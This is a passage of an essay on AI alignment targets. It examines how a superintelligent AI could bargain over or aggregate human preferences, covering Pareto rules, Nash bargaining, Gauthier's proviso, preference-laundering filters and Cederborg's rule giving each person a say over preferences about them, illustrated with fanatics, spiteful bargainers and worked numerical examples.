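Majority rule is dangerous because the winners can ignore everyone else. The opposite approach is to allow only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as Davidad, used this idea in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). He thinks that people who use powerful AI to bring the world through its most dangerous period have a duty to get as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He suggested using Nash bargaining to find a plan, with the random draw as the disagreement point.

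When Cederborg objected to the draw, Dalrymple explained that the person drawn could choose only among Pareto improvements, measured against a world with no superintelligence. A fanatic who won the draw could not choose hell for heretics, because they would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Dalrymple had in mind an AI that performs limited tasks and has a shutdown timer, so his plan was less ambitious than a value bargain.

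A reader of Cederborg's post worked through an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each. An AI can make twenty more cakes and can also torture people. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake for himself and torture for the heretics, and he dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, the heretics each gain 1, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, and nobody is tortured.

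The reader admitted this split was not especially fair, but thought it better than what the fanatic could get from the unrestricted draw. It is also the Nash solution when everyone keeps their one cake if talks fail. If each heretic gets h new cakes, the fanatic gains 20 − 18h, and the product h⁹(20 − 18h) is largest at h = 1. A fanatic who didn't care what the heretics had would get two new cakes, like everyone else. The guarantee protects the heretics from torture, but the fanatic's spite still earns him nine extra cakes.

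### The man who cannot be bought

Cederborg thinks that for a population of billions there are no Pareto improvements. A man might believe that a being as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI which neglects this duty is unethical. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever share of the resources he gets. He is therefore worse off than with no AI if the AI spares heretics, and the heretics are worse off if it punishes them. This man and one heretic who objects to being punished are enough to rule out every option.

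A more capable AI could think of more options, but that does not help when one person demands what another refuses. Cederborg also describes two stricter fanatics who disagree about what heresy is. Everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them, so between them they would veto any improvement in anybody's life.

The reader with the cakes suggested that the AI could bake all twenty and then dismantle itself, leaving no unethical AI in the world. But he acknowledged that the man presumably cares about what has happened as well as the final outcome. He later proposed that the AI could build a successor that is unable to punish anyone, and so has no duty to, or many human-level AIs that each improve the world without controlling it. Cederborg replied that the man would object to the decision to build either, because an AI that makes this decision has determined the fate of the world and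 let the heretics go.

The reader's other main reply was that the man's view might not survive idealisation. Heretics already go unpunished, and the man tolerates ordinary trade that benefits them. He might also find that heresy means nothing once he knows the truth about the universe. Cederborg answered that the man objects to who is in charge, so his complaint is not undermined by heretics going unpunished today. Cederborg also thinks the view is simple enough to be stable. The man calls the AI unethical without weighing its good deeds against its bad ones, just as people call someone a murderer whatever good he does later. Many people blame someone for failing in a grave duty, and many care who holds power for reasons other than what they will get from it. The objection needs only one person among billions who combines these attitudes with a belief that heretics must be punished, and who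 still holds them after reflection.

The reader proposed changing the comparison, so that each option is compared with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. The man can't then complain that the AI exists, because it exists either way. Cederborg responded with a second man, who doesn't consider something a person if it never acts, and so doesn't consider it unethical. This man is content with an idle AI, but objects as soon as it does anything while sparing the heretics. The reader found him much less convincing than the first man, but agreed that people who want the reverse of whatever others want make it very likely that no Pareto improvements exist.

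Cederborg is probably right about the strict rule. It gives each of 8 billion people an absolute veto, and the evidence on reflection gives little reason to expect all of them to become flexible. But people who bear no ill will towards anyone can also leave the AI with no permissible action. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want the AI to rebuild a temple from the same stones. One wants the older temple that the stones came from, the other wants the newer one that replaced it, and neither will accept an AI that builds the other's temple.

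Economists often recommend policies as Pareto improvements without asking whether anyone wants heretics to burn. Cederborg thinks this is harmless in a debate about economic policy, where such people are no real obstacle, but a bargain over values gives them a veto. Dalrymple asked only for plans as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements, which suggests a looser rule, but someone would then have to decide which objections to override.

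Cederborg expects any such rule to favour people who are only just willing to take a bribe. In the cake example, if the fanatic minds a heretic's cake nine times as much as he values his own, the Nash solution gives each heretic a fifth of a cake and the fanatic 18.2 of the twenty cakes. The more spiteful he is, the closer he gets to having all twenty. Ignoring people with an absolute veto would therefore give most of the gains to people whose spite falls just short of a veto.

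The guarantee also depends on how good the world without the AI would be. Cederborg considers a case in which, if this AI never acts, someone else eventually launches a misaligned one that kills everybody. The heretics then have to accept any future slightly better for them than being killed, even a very bad one. A fanatic who is content to see them die gives up little by holding out for such a future.

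### Masters and slaves

The bargain could also start from what each person would have if nobody had gained by harming anyone else. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) describes morality as a bargain among self-interested people and calls their starting point the "initial bargaining position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this term with Rawls's "original position" and the older "state of nature".

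Gauthier constrains this position with a condition he calls the proviso, which forbids people from making themselves better off by worsening the situation of others. By his definition, I worsen your situation if you end up worse off than you would have been in my absence. He derives the proviso from the philosopher Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who required anyone who takes land to leave "enough, and as good" for everybody else. Gauthier rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever results when people do not cooperate, and Harsanyi's proposal to start from the point that the parties' threats create.

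He explains the need for the proviso with a story about masters who hold slaves by force. Since force is expensive, the masters offer to give it up if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Some invented numbers show why both sides might agree. Suppose that a master and a slave would each produce 10 a year if they had nothing to do with each other. Under slavery, the master takes 8 of the slave's 10 and spends 3 on overseers, so he has 15. The slave keeps 2, but the whippings are as bad for her as losing 2, so in effect she has nothing. Ending the coercion would save 5, and splitting this equally would give the master 17.5 and the slave 2.5. She would then be giving him 7.5 a year to avoid being whipped.

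Both prefer this to slavery, but once the overseers have gone, the slave has no reason to keep paying. Gauthier concludes that rational people would not keep such an agreement. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes his argument that it would be irrational to be disposed to make "unproductive transfers", in which the giver gives something up and gets nothing in return. Under the proviso, the two would bargain from 10 each, and the master could not demand payment for ending the slavery.

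The same reasoning removes the fanatics' advantage in the parliament. A ballot for hell gives them bargaining power only because it would make the heretics worse off than if there were no fanatics, so under the proviso the heretics need not concede anything to have it withdrawn. The proviso also covers harm that people are already doing, whereas a bargain that started from the world without the AI would guarantee a real slaveholder his 15.

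### Does the proviso work on people who hate?

Gauthier's argument for the proviso depends on the slave's ability to stop complying with the bargain. In a value bargain, a very powerful AI carries out the agreement, so nobody can stop complying, and an unfair bargain would last as long as a fair one. A designer who wants the proviso therefore needs a moral reason for it, such as Rawls's view that a bargain cannot be fair if it starts from an unacceptable position. Lehning observes in *Right Constraints?* that rights are the basis of Gauthier's agreement and not something the parties agree on, so somebody has to decide what belongs to whom before the bargaining begins.

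Comparing someone's situation with what it would be in another person's absence also goes wrong when people are spiteful. Suppose Ann grows 10 units of food on her own land, and Ben minds every unit she has as much as he would value one of his own. If we measure his situation by utility, he is 10 worse off than if she did not exist. Gauthier allows people to worsen another's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own through interaction with that person. Ben could argue that this entitles him to burn her crop.

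Gauthier avoids this result by assuming that the parties take no interest in one another's interests, which he calls non-tuism. This suits his project of showing that even people without fellow feeling have reason to accept moral limits. Morris notes that Gauthier holds the resulting morality to bind people who do care about others as well. But a value bargain includes everyone's actual wishes, and the assumption removes love as well as spite, sadism and the desire to dominate before the bargaining starts. A designer could keep those wishes and measure harm by property and physical safety instead of utility. Ben would then have no excuse for burning the crop, but the designer would have to choose which losses count as harm.

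A sadist could also ask the AI to create new people for him to torture. They would not exist in his absence, so the test has no baseline for them, and they aren't parties to the bargain. The philosopher Wayne Sumner argued that which beings a contract theory protects depends partly on whom the contractors care about, and Morris came to agree. On this view, the new people are safe only if one of the parties insists on it.

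The last difficulty arises even if everybody obeys the proviso. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented an "Inequality Glutton", who wants to have more than other people, to show that Gauthier's way of dividing the gains can give strange results. Unlike the Nash solution, Gauthier's rule compares what each party gives up with the most that party could have claimed, and makes the largest of these proportional concessions as small as possible.

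Suppose that the Glutton and Ann are dividing one unit, that each gets nothing without a deal, and that his utility is his share minus hers. He can claim at most the whole unit. She can claim at most half, because he would rather have no deal than let her get more than he does. If she gets x, she concedes a fraction 1 − 2x of her claim and he concedes a fraction 2x of his. The two fractions are equal when x is a quarter, so he gets three quarters, just as the spiteful Ben does under the Nash solution.

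Morris replies that Gauthier does not intend his theory to be judged by whether its results match our intuitions, and that other people might refuse to cooperate with a Glutton until he stops caring about having more than they do. That is a plausible remedy in a business partnership, but in a bargain that is supposed to include everyone, refusing to deal with him until he changes what he wants means deciding that his preference does not count.

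### Spite without any power to harm

None of these disagreement points removes the advantage that Ben gets from preferring waste to Ann's success, but the advantage shrinks if the fallback gives both of them something. Suppose each is guaranteed a share c of the unit if talks fail, which leaves 1 − 2c to gain by agreeing. If Ben minds Ann's share s times as much as he values his own, the Nash solution gives him half of the unit plus a fraction s/(2(1 + s)) of that remainder. At s = 1, he gets three quarters if the fallback is nothing, 55% if each is guaranteed 40%, and exactly half if each is guaranteed half.

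The resources people have today are tiny compared with what a superintelligence could produce. If the bargain starts from the world without the AI, almost all the gains depend on reaching agreement, so spite has nearly its full effect. A designer could instead divide the whole future equally in advance and let the parties bargain only over trades. That would help a great deal, but it would settle the largest question, how to divide the future, without any bargaining.

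Spite could still affect the trades. In an earlier example, the unit had two dimensions and each party cared about only one, so both could get everything they wanted. Suppose Ann and Ben start with half of each dimension and Ben is spiteful with s = 1. He will trade, but under the Nash solution Ann ends up with only three quarters of the dimension she cares about. Ben has no use for the last quarter and keeps it only because he minds her having it.

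A designer can choose a disagreement point that exactly cancels Ben's advantage. If Ann were guaranteed a third of the unit and Ben nothing, the Nash solution would give them half each. But the right handicap depends on how spiteful Ben is, so the designer would need to measure his spite and to know that it really was spite. The farmer who has to spend half the unit on drainage has the same utilities over divisions of the whole unit, but the same guarantee for Ann would leave him with a twelfth of the unit after draining his land, and her with five twelfths. A designer willing to inspect Ben's motives and put him at a disadvantage because of them could more simply leave the spite out of his utility function.

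## Can hostile preferences be filtered out by a general rule?

A designer who wants to leave spite out of Ben's utility function needs a rule that would work for all eight billion people. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, mostly to help utilitarians, who want to maximize total satisfaction but would rather not count a sadist's. Removing or altering some preferences before combining the rest is called laundering, and a designer can do it before a bargain as easily as before adding up satisfaction. The proposals differ mainly in how much they remove.

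### Is there anything wrong with malicious pleasure?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart saw no reason to exclude sadistic pleasure. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, he imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and who delights in the thought. Smart prefers this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant holds the same false belief but grieves over it. His reason is that the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. Smart thinks we find him repugnant only because the sadists we know of do harm. He compares us to people who can't stand cheese because they got an electric shock whenever they tasted it as children.

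Smart didn't press the point, because he thought the harm real sadists do is reason enough to condemn them. That is a fair answer for a utilitarian, who weighs the victim's pain against the sadist's pleasure. But a bargaining sadist can win concessions in return for not doing harm, and the people he would like to hurt may not be parties to the bargain.

*Evil pleasure*, a paper on sadism and well-being, examines whether a sadist's pleasure makes him better off or only satisfies him. If it only satisfies him, a bargain over well-being could ignore that pleasure without a special rule. But someone would then have to decide which satisfactions are good for people.

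### Preferences that a person would disown

The mildest kind of laundering relies on a person's own preferences. Goodin, in *Laundering preferences*, contrasts it with the usual protection against nasty majorities, which is to give people rights that block certain outcomes, however many people want them. He thinks rights come too late, because a government that counts a wish to degrade people has already shown them disrespect, even if no policy follows. He would rather not count the wish, and he looks for reasons for excluding it that the person who has it could not easily reject.

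He finds five. First, a person's choice may misrepresent what he wants, perhaps because he was ignorant. Second, he may wish that he did not have the preference. Idealisation would already deal with both cases. Third, people may agree to forgo their meddlesome wishes about one another. This appeals to anyone who has as much to fear from others' meddling as he could gain from his own, but it would not appeal to Cederborg's fanatics, who would give up far more than they got.

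The fourth reason, which Goodin takes from Hegel's discussion of masters and slaves, applies to sadists. A sadist who likes to humiliate people enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. If public policy reduced men to the level of dogs, the sadist would lose what he enjoys. His own wishes therefore imply a preference for policies that respect human dignity, whatever he demands. This argument only covers people whose pleasure lies in humiliation. The students who chose to grind up pill bugs did not need their victims to have any social standing. Even a sadist who wants to humiliate people could ask for a policy that respects everyone except his chosen victims.

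Goodin's last reason is that anybody who counts preferences out of respect for people cannot consistently count a wish to degrade them. This would exclude the cruel preferences of a sadist who is proud of them, but the argument no longer relies on his own preferences. Goodin accepts that we may want to filter out more than a person's own preferences justify, and that we would then have to appeal to ideals.

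Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the community as the discussion went on. A designer might therefore count only the preferences that people would be willing to defend in public. I expect this would remove selfishness more reliably than hatred. Goodin mentions that people may be more fanatical as voters than in private life, since a single vote almost never changes the result and requires no sacrifice. A believer who would never hurt his neighbour might still publicly call for heretics to be punished.

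### A list of bad motives

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi first idealises people's preferences, much as CEV does, and calls the results their true preferences. He then excludes any that are sadistic, envious, resentful or malicious, however well informed the person is.

Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences because he thinks utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, Harsanyi writes, "but not with his whole personality". His other preferences count like everyone else's.

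That reason does not directly apply to a value bargain. People who enter a bargain because they expect to gain from it have not promised one another any goodwill, so a designer who adopts Harsanyi's list needs another argument for it.

The list is also hard to apply, because it consists of examples and its words can be ambiguous. "Resentment" could mean a petty grudge or the anger of someone who has been badly wronged. Harsanyi knew he had no general criterion. In a footnote, he discusses the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only people's legitimate interests but gave no clear test of legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

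### Ignoring every wish about other people

A designer could avoid judging motives by excluding every preference about other people, whether kind or cruel. BLTC Research summarises the best-known version, from Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which distinguishes personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what others do or get. Dworkin thinks counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Your wish to be rich and mine should both count, but if my wish that you be poor counts too, your interests get less weight than mine.

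As Goodin reads him, Dworkin wanted rights that forbid the decisions external preferences would probably have produced. He did not propose to delete those preferences one by one, though a designer who knows what everybody wants could do so.

Counting kind preferences also distorts the result. Ng (1999) shows this in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* with an example of two people, one who cares only about his own welfare and one who cares about her own welfare plus half of his.

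| | His welfare | Her welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Outcome y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Outcome x has higher total welfare, but y has higher total utility, because total utility counts his welfare one and a half times. If she were spiteful to the same degree, it would count his welfare at only half weight.

Gauthier's non-tuism has a similar effect because it disregards any interest people take in one another. Rawls made much the same assumption about the parties in his theory. According to Morris, Gauthier sometimes gave double counting as a reason for non-tuism in conversation. Gauthier also thought that people should not be exploited through their affection for others.

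The spite model supports him on that, because the kinder Ben was, the less he got under the Nash solution. If the designer drops every concern for others, s, the measure of Ben's spite, becomes zero. The designer could instead drop only the spite.

| Ben's attitude to Ann's share | s | Ann's share, no filter | Ann's share, all concern dropped | Ann's share, only spite dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
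| Minds it as much as he values his own | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mildly kind | −0.25 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Values it half as much as his own | −0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Values it twice as much as his own | −2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Either filter removes the advantage Ben gets from spite. The full filter also keeps him from ending up with nothing when he is fairly kind.

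In the last row, Ben might be Ann's father. Both would prefer that Ann had the whole unit, but the full filter gives them half each. Sen and Williams point out that discounting people's wishes about others can conflict with Pareto optimality, and they are willing to give up Pareto optimality if rights matter in themselves. Here the conflict does little harm, since Ben can give Ann his half afterwards.

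A filter that deletes preferences about what happens to others also deletes compassionate ones, and the result is harder for a bargainer to correct if he cares about somebody who has no share in the bargain. Suppose Ben wants artificial minds to work for him and is indifferent to their suffering. Their work is worth 0.1 of the unit to him, and Ann would give up 0.4 of hers to prevent it. If both preferences counted, she could give him enough of hers to drop the plan, and both would be better off. But the filter keeps Ben's preference because it concerns what he gets, and deletes Ann's because it concerns what happens to others. The minds therefore suffer, although nobody in the bargain has a hostile preference.

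Rawls could leave out altruism because his parties choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it, so even selfish people have to consider how everyone would fare. The parties to a value bargain know who they are, so if the designer removes their concern for others, nothing else gives them a reason to take others into account.

### Counting only how people feel

Ng agrees that we shouldn't count people's concern for others, but he thinks Dworkin's rule also excludes the grief they feel for others, which should count. Suppose one of two people has to die, and they draw lots. One has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. A mother's grief is about her child, but it may make her suffer more than starvation would.

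Ng therefore distinguishes between minding and being concerned. Minding is being happier or unhappier because of how others fare, and he counts it as part of a person's welfare. Being concerned means preferring that others do well (or badly) even if it makes no difference to how one feels. To show that concern doesn't depend on minding, he imagines a devil who offers a choice of two buttons. One gives you slightly more happiness and sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives you slightly less happiness and everyone else a pleasant life. Either way, you will forget the choice and never know what happened to the others. Ng expects most people to press the second button, though they will never get any satisfaction from it. He would not count this preference, because the total already includes the other people's welfare.

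This rule counts only feelings, so it gives no weight to secret spite or to a conviction that heretics must burn. It does count the sadist's enjoyment, but not whether his victims are real. A superintelligent AI could therefore give him perfect imitations that feel nothing, which would put him in the position of Smart's deluded sadist. His delegate in the parliament would have no reason to insist on real victims, so nobody would have to make large concessions to protect them.

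This is the most promising feature of a welfare rule, but it has a serious drawback. The rule ignores everyone's wish that their lives be real. A mother's delegate would be equally content with her living child and with a convincing copy that has no inner life. Ng accepts consequences of this sort. He gives no independent weight to a preference for a less happy life in the real world over a happier one attached to a pleasure machine. Many people would reject a bargain that treated them this way, even if they were not hostile to anyone.

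The rule also gives weight to distress that some people might bring on themselves. Sen and Williams mention the economist James Mirrlees's suggestion that if a man upset by what a woman reads could decide not to be unhappy about it, we might ignore the effect on him. But a believer who lies awake because heretics are free would probably say that he can't choose not to be distressed.

### The selfish bastards

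In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky refused to filter out hatred. The Arbital article also leaves it unfiltered in the first attempt at extrapolation, but keeps a filter as a fallback for what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem, a variation on Yudkowsky's earlier worry that four fifths of humanity might vote to permit torture.

Suppose that 90% of people, however well we idealise them, want a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. They would value being personal "God-Emperors" so much that the other 10% could not outbid them, even in a parliament that lets minorities concentrate their influence. The people funding and building the AI belong to the 10% and must decide whether to allow this outcome.

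The usual reasons for letting everyone decide do not help here. The builders want to be fair to the majority, but also to the artificial people. They need not worry about losing the majority's support, because in this scenario they never had it. They also cannot defer to a wiser process, because by their own standards this one has gone wrong. The article proposes a staged procedure.

1. The AI works out what everyone's idealised preferences would agree on, as though nobody were going to check the result. If an idealised person would worry about the check, the AI deletes the worry, so that the prospect of a veto cannot shape the outcome.
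2. The AI does the same for the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and gives their joint volition one vote on everyone's result. They can approve or reject it but not amend it. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they might get something better by refusing.
3. If they approve, the AI carries out the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI starts again with all living people. This time it discards every idealised decision process that, if it held unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare.
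5. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The article describes the filter as the smallest that would work and defends it on grounds of fairness, as poetic justice. The filter excludes a person, or part of a person, according to how he would treat others if nobody could stop him, whereas Harsanyi's list classifies wishes.

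The rule excludes people who are merely selfish, such as Ann and the indifferent Ben, who would each take the whole unit if they had the power. Only the kind Bens in the spite model would pass, whereas Dworkin's distinction would remove their kindness. The rule also excludes a hermit who never thinks about other people, though he wouldn't hurt anybody.

The filter may also miss people it was meant to exclude. A man who wants to own artificial slaves might be considerate to every living human, and his slaves do not exist yet. If "others" means living humans, he passes, and the second result could be as bad as the first. If it means anyone who might ever exist, the filter could exclude most of humanity, because few people have thought about artificial minds. The contributors' second vote guards against the narrow reading, but it can only turn the AI off.

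The outcome then depends on the contributors. If some are fanatics, the result of the vote may depend on how the AI combines the contributors' wishes. But the fanatics would have much less to bargain with than in the parliament, because contributors can only say yes or no to a proposal.

### Six test parties

All of these rules work on somebody who is openly and simply cruel, or nearly all of them do. Six people make better tests:

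- a sadist who wants live victims and is proud of it;
- a believer who thinks heretics ought to suffer and takes no pleasure in the thought;
- a parent who wants her child's murderer to suffer in prison because he deserves it;
- a man who objects when others have more than he does and says that inequality is unjust, but who may just be envious;
- an activist who wants to close all livestock farms for the animals' sake, which would ruin the farmers, though she wishes them no harm;
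- a status-seeker who wants to rank above everyone he knows.

In the table, "in" means the rule counts the wish and "out" means it does not. The Goodin column covers only the reasons that rely on a person's own preferences.

| | Goodin | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Gauthier and Rawls | Ng | Yudkowsky's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadist | In | Out | Out | Out | Pleasure counts | Out |
| Believer | In | Unclear | Out | Out | Only distress counts | Out |
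| Parent | In | Out, if this is resentment | Out | Out | Only distress counts | In |
| Egalitarian | In | Out, if envious | Out | Out | Only distress counts | In |
| Activist | In | In | Out | Out | Only distress counts | In, if she would heed the farmers |
| Status-seeker | In | Unclear | In | Out | Pleasure counts | Depends on how he would rule |

Most people would presumably want to exclude the sadist and the believer, and to include the activist and a sincere egalitarian. They would disagree about the parent and the status-seeker. No column in the table matches these judgments.

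The sadist passes a test based on his own preferences because he does not want to be different, unless Goodin's argument about dignity applies to him.

The believer who wants heretics punished is harder to exclude because he feels no malice. He thinks he is doing his duty and may even be sorry for the heretics, so nothing on Harsanyi's list clearly applies to him. Laundering his preferences by his own standards could make them worse. Goodin includes moral principles among the higher-order preferences that can override a person's other wishes, and the believer's principles would override his pity. Yudkowsky's fallback excludes him if he would ignore what happens to heretics. But if he believes that punishment saves their souls, he can claim to care about their welfare, and the fallback doesn't exclude him.

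The word "resentment" makes Harsanyi's list of exclusions too broad. The parent of the murdered child wants a punishment that many criminal courts would impose, yet the list would exclude her preference along with a grudge over a parking space. Dworkin's distinction treats her like the sadist, since both want something to happen to another person. Gauthier's assumption would remove her love for her child as well as her anger at the murderer. Ng would count her grief and any relief the punishment brought her, but an AI could provide that relief by telling her falsely that the murderer was in prison.

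Dworkin's rule excludes the egalitarian's view of justice along with any envy, whether or not he is sincere. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses political and moral preferences separately from altruistic and antisocial ones. That distinction could separate a belief in equality from spite, but the religious believer would claim the same protection for his view of heretics, which is also a moral one.

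The worst mistake of a filter that removes external preferences would be to exclude the animal-rights activist. She wants something for the animals, which is an external preference, while farmers want to earn a living, which is a personal one. The filter would leave the farmers unopposed, and Arbital's reassurance to animal-rights activists would no longer hold. Filtering by effects, with a rule against any wish whose fulfilment would harm somebody, would also exclude her, along with most people who want something that others are competing for.

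The status-seeker can get past Dworkin's distinction by rewording his preference. "I want everyone else to be below me" is about what others get, but he can express the same wish as "I want to be first," which is about what he gets. Chang lists personal preferences based on external ones separately. For example, a man who despises some group might want a home on a street where none of them live, and describe this as a preference about his own surroundings. Yudkowsky's fallback depends on what the status-seeker would do with power. It would include a man who only wants to win at chess and exclude one who would make himself king and forget about his subjects.

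Yudkowsky's fallback does best on these six, mainly because it depends on how a person would treat others in general. But it requires the AI to make very demanding predictions, and it can exclude all of a selfish person's harmless wishes because of something he would have done with a power he will never have.

### Can a designer read motives from preferences?

To apply Harsanyi's list, someone has to tell envy from a sense of justice, and spite from thrift. Morris gives a simple formula that helps show what this involves, in which a person's utility is w times her own payoff plus y times another person's. She is an egoist if y is zero, a pure altruist if w is zero, and spiteful if y is negative. To remove her spite, a designer has to find y and set it to zero.

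The designer can't tell whether Ben is spiteful by watching how he ranks different ways to divide the whole unit. Ann loses whatever Ben gains, so he prefers the division that gives him the most whether he is selfish, spiteful or mildly kind. The designer needs options that change Ann's payoff but not Ben's, as the lever does. A spiteful Ben pulls the lever, but the farmer with land to drain leaves it alone.

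Similar tests would separate other pairs of motives. Someone could be given the chance to take 5 from the richer of two strangers, who have 10 and 5, and throw it away. A person who only envies people who have more than he does has no reason to do this. An egalitarian who thinks equality matters in itself has some reason to, though he may also dislike the waste. If the prisoner turned out to be innocent, the parent would want him released, while the sadist wouldn't care. An AI could therefore infer a good deal about a person's motives from a utility function that covers enough imaginary situations, and a hypothetical bargain already assumes that the AI knows such a function for everybody.

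The status-seeker's preferences are harder to filter because the formula requires a separate figure for his own payoff. If rank is part of that payoff, y is zero and he has no spite to remove. If it is not, he wants others to have less. Choosing between these descriptions means deciding whether rank is a legitimate thing to want for oneself, and we cannot learn that from his choices.

Two people can also make the same choices for different reasons. *Evil pleasure* describes a Sadistic Superhero who fights crime and sometimes causes suffering in the process. Suppose that he enjoys the suffering but would never hurt an innocent person, or a guilty one more than justice requires. A colleague makes the same choices from duty and gets no pleasure from them. If their preferences match in every possible situation, no choice offered to them will distinguish them, and a bargain will treat them alike.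 Harsanyi would presumably want to exclude the sadist's wish and keep his colleague's. This difference may not matter to a designer who cares only about what the AI does, but it would matter for idealisation, because new information might change one man's mind and not the other's.

Goodin would look beyond rankings, because he thinks we need to know why people want what they want. He complains that economists treat a preference as a mere ordering of options. A superintelligent AI might be able to learn people's reasons by examining their minds, as in Arbital's example of the campaigner against green shoes.

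But few people have only one motive. Suppose the parent wants the murderer locked up for 20 years, partly because she believes he deserves it, partly because she fears for other children, and partly because she hates him. The AI might predict that without the hatred she would ask for 15 years, and count that wish instead. This procedure is definite, but it assumes that the hatred can be removed without changing the rest of her, which is doubtful if her idea of what he deserves developed from her hatred. There are many possible versions of her without the hatred, and the designer would have to choose one.

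Morris instead considers disregarding preferences because of where they came from. He wants to find out whether morality can be justified to someone who has not already absorbed it from society, so he leaves out feelings that society has taught people. A designer could use the same idea to exclude the hatred of the founder's grandchildren, which came from a plan to gain leverage. But their neighbours learned kindness from their own parents and grandparents, and a rule that ignored everything people were taught would exclude that kindness too. To exclude only the hatred, the designer would have to say which kinds of teaching are acceptable.

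None of the rules so far gives any role to the people these wishes are about. A heretic knows that he does not want to be burned, and he could say so without knowing why the believer wants to burn him.

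## Can each person be given a say over preferences about them?

Cederborg proposes giving the heretic a say rather than judging the believer's motives. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* adds a rule to the parliament, stated for an ordinary man called Steve. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if either the preference counts as concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule applies to everyone else. This section calls the two conditions the concern clause and the approval clause.

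### Taking hell off the ballot

The heretics gave in to the fanatics because they had to treat every ballot for the maximum punishment as a real chance of suffering it. Under the modified rule, the AI ignores the wish to hurt a heretic because that wish is about her, isn't a form of concern for her, and would never have her approval. The fanatics still take part and vote for whatever else they want, such as a world in which their own community flourishes.

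In the invented example with one fanatic in a hundred, a heretic expected about −9,999 if talks failed. Under the rule, she expects 0.99 if the fanatics' remaining wishes make no difference to her. She then has no reason to accept the lesser punishment, which is worth −1,000 to her, and the fanatics' delegates no longer have a reason to propose it. Cederborg offered the rule to show that the flaw in PCEV could be avoided. He describes a large family of possible designs rather than a finished one, and thinks that almost any ordinary reading of the rule would remove the fanatics' threat.

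The rule also deals with a problem that a ban on threats left unsolved. When hell was 1,000 times as bad as a good future was good, a man who came to love the idea of running a hell raised his share of the future from 1% to 11%. Under Cederborg's rule he stays at 1%, so nobody gains by learning to hate or by raising grandchildren who do. The spiteful Ben also loses his advantage, because his dislike of Ann's share is about Ann and she would not approve of it. Any kindness he has passes the concern clause. The result is the same as deleting only his spite, but Ann's objection is enough, so nobody has to declare that spite is bad.

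### What a group wants for one of its members

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that a superintelligent AI that wants to hurt Steve will eventually find ways around restrictions on its actions, so his safety depends on what the AI wants for him in the first place. An AI that takes its goal from billions of people gives him almost no influence over that. Cederborg therefore thinks a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them it adopts. He calls this condition Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence and considers it necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

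He then argues that no AI built to do what a group wants can meet the condition. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI could change him with no side effects. The whole group, including Dave, agrees about everything else, such as how strongly each person feels and that the group's will is for the cracking to stop. Nobody has any view about personal autonomy or about obeying the group. To do what this group wants, the AI must change Dave against his wishes, which gives him no say.

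The argument works, but it covers less than it seems to. Suppose that Dave and the others bargain under Nash's rule and the disagreement point is the world as it is. Altering Dave would leave him worse off than no agreement, so the AI leaves him alone unless the others offer him a deal he prefers to no agreement. By Cederborg's definition, that AI does not do what the group wants, so his proof does not rule it out. But such a bargain gives everyone a veto over everything, which left the AI with no permissible action when one man insisted on punishing heretics. Cederborg suggests thinking of that veto as trillions of separate constraints, many of them one person's demands about another person's fate. His condition would give Steve a say over the constraints that refer only to him, which is in effect a veto with a limited scope.

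Cederborg thinks people expect a group's will to be good for its members because they imagine a group that exists before anyone defines it and would object if the AI hurt somebody. He compares a group and its members to a man called Gregg and his cells. Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and would rather leave none of his cells alive, so an AI that does what he wants will kill every one of them without malfunctioning. A group is likewise a different kind of thing from the people in it. What it "wants" depends on how the designer combines their wishes, so a designer who adds protections for Steve isn't thwarting a group will that already existed.

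That answers people who think the protections distort humanity's true will, but it doesn't make the protections neutral. One commenter on the January 2025 post remarked that anyone who combines thousands of people's values has to make value judgements to resolve their disagreements, and so ends up aligning the AI with what he himself thinks is good. The same applies to a designer who decides that Dave's wishes about Dave should take priority over everybody else's.

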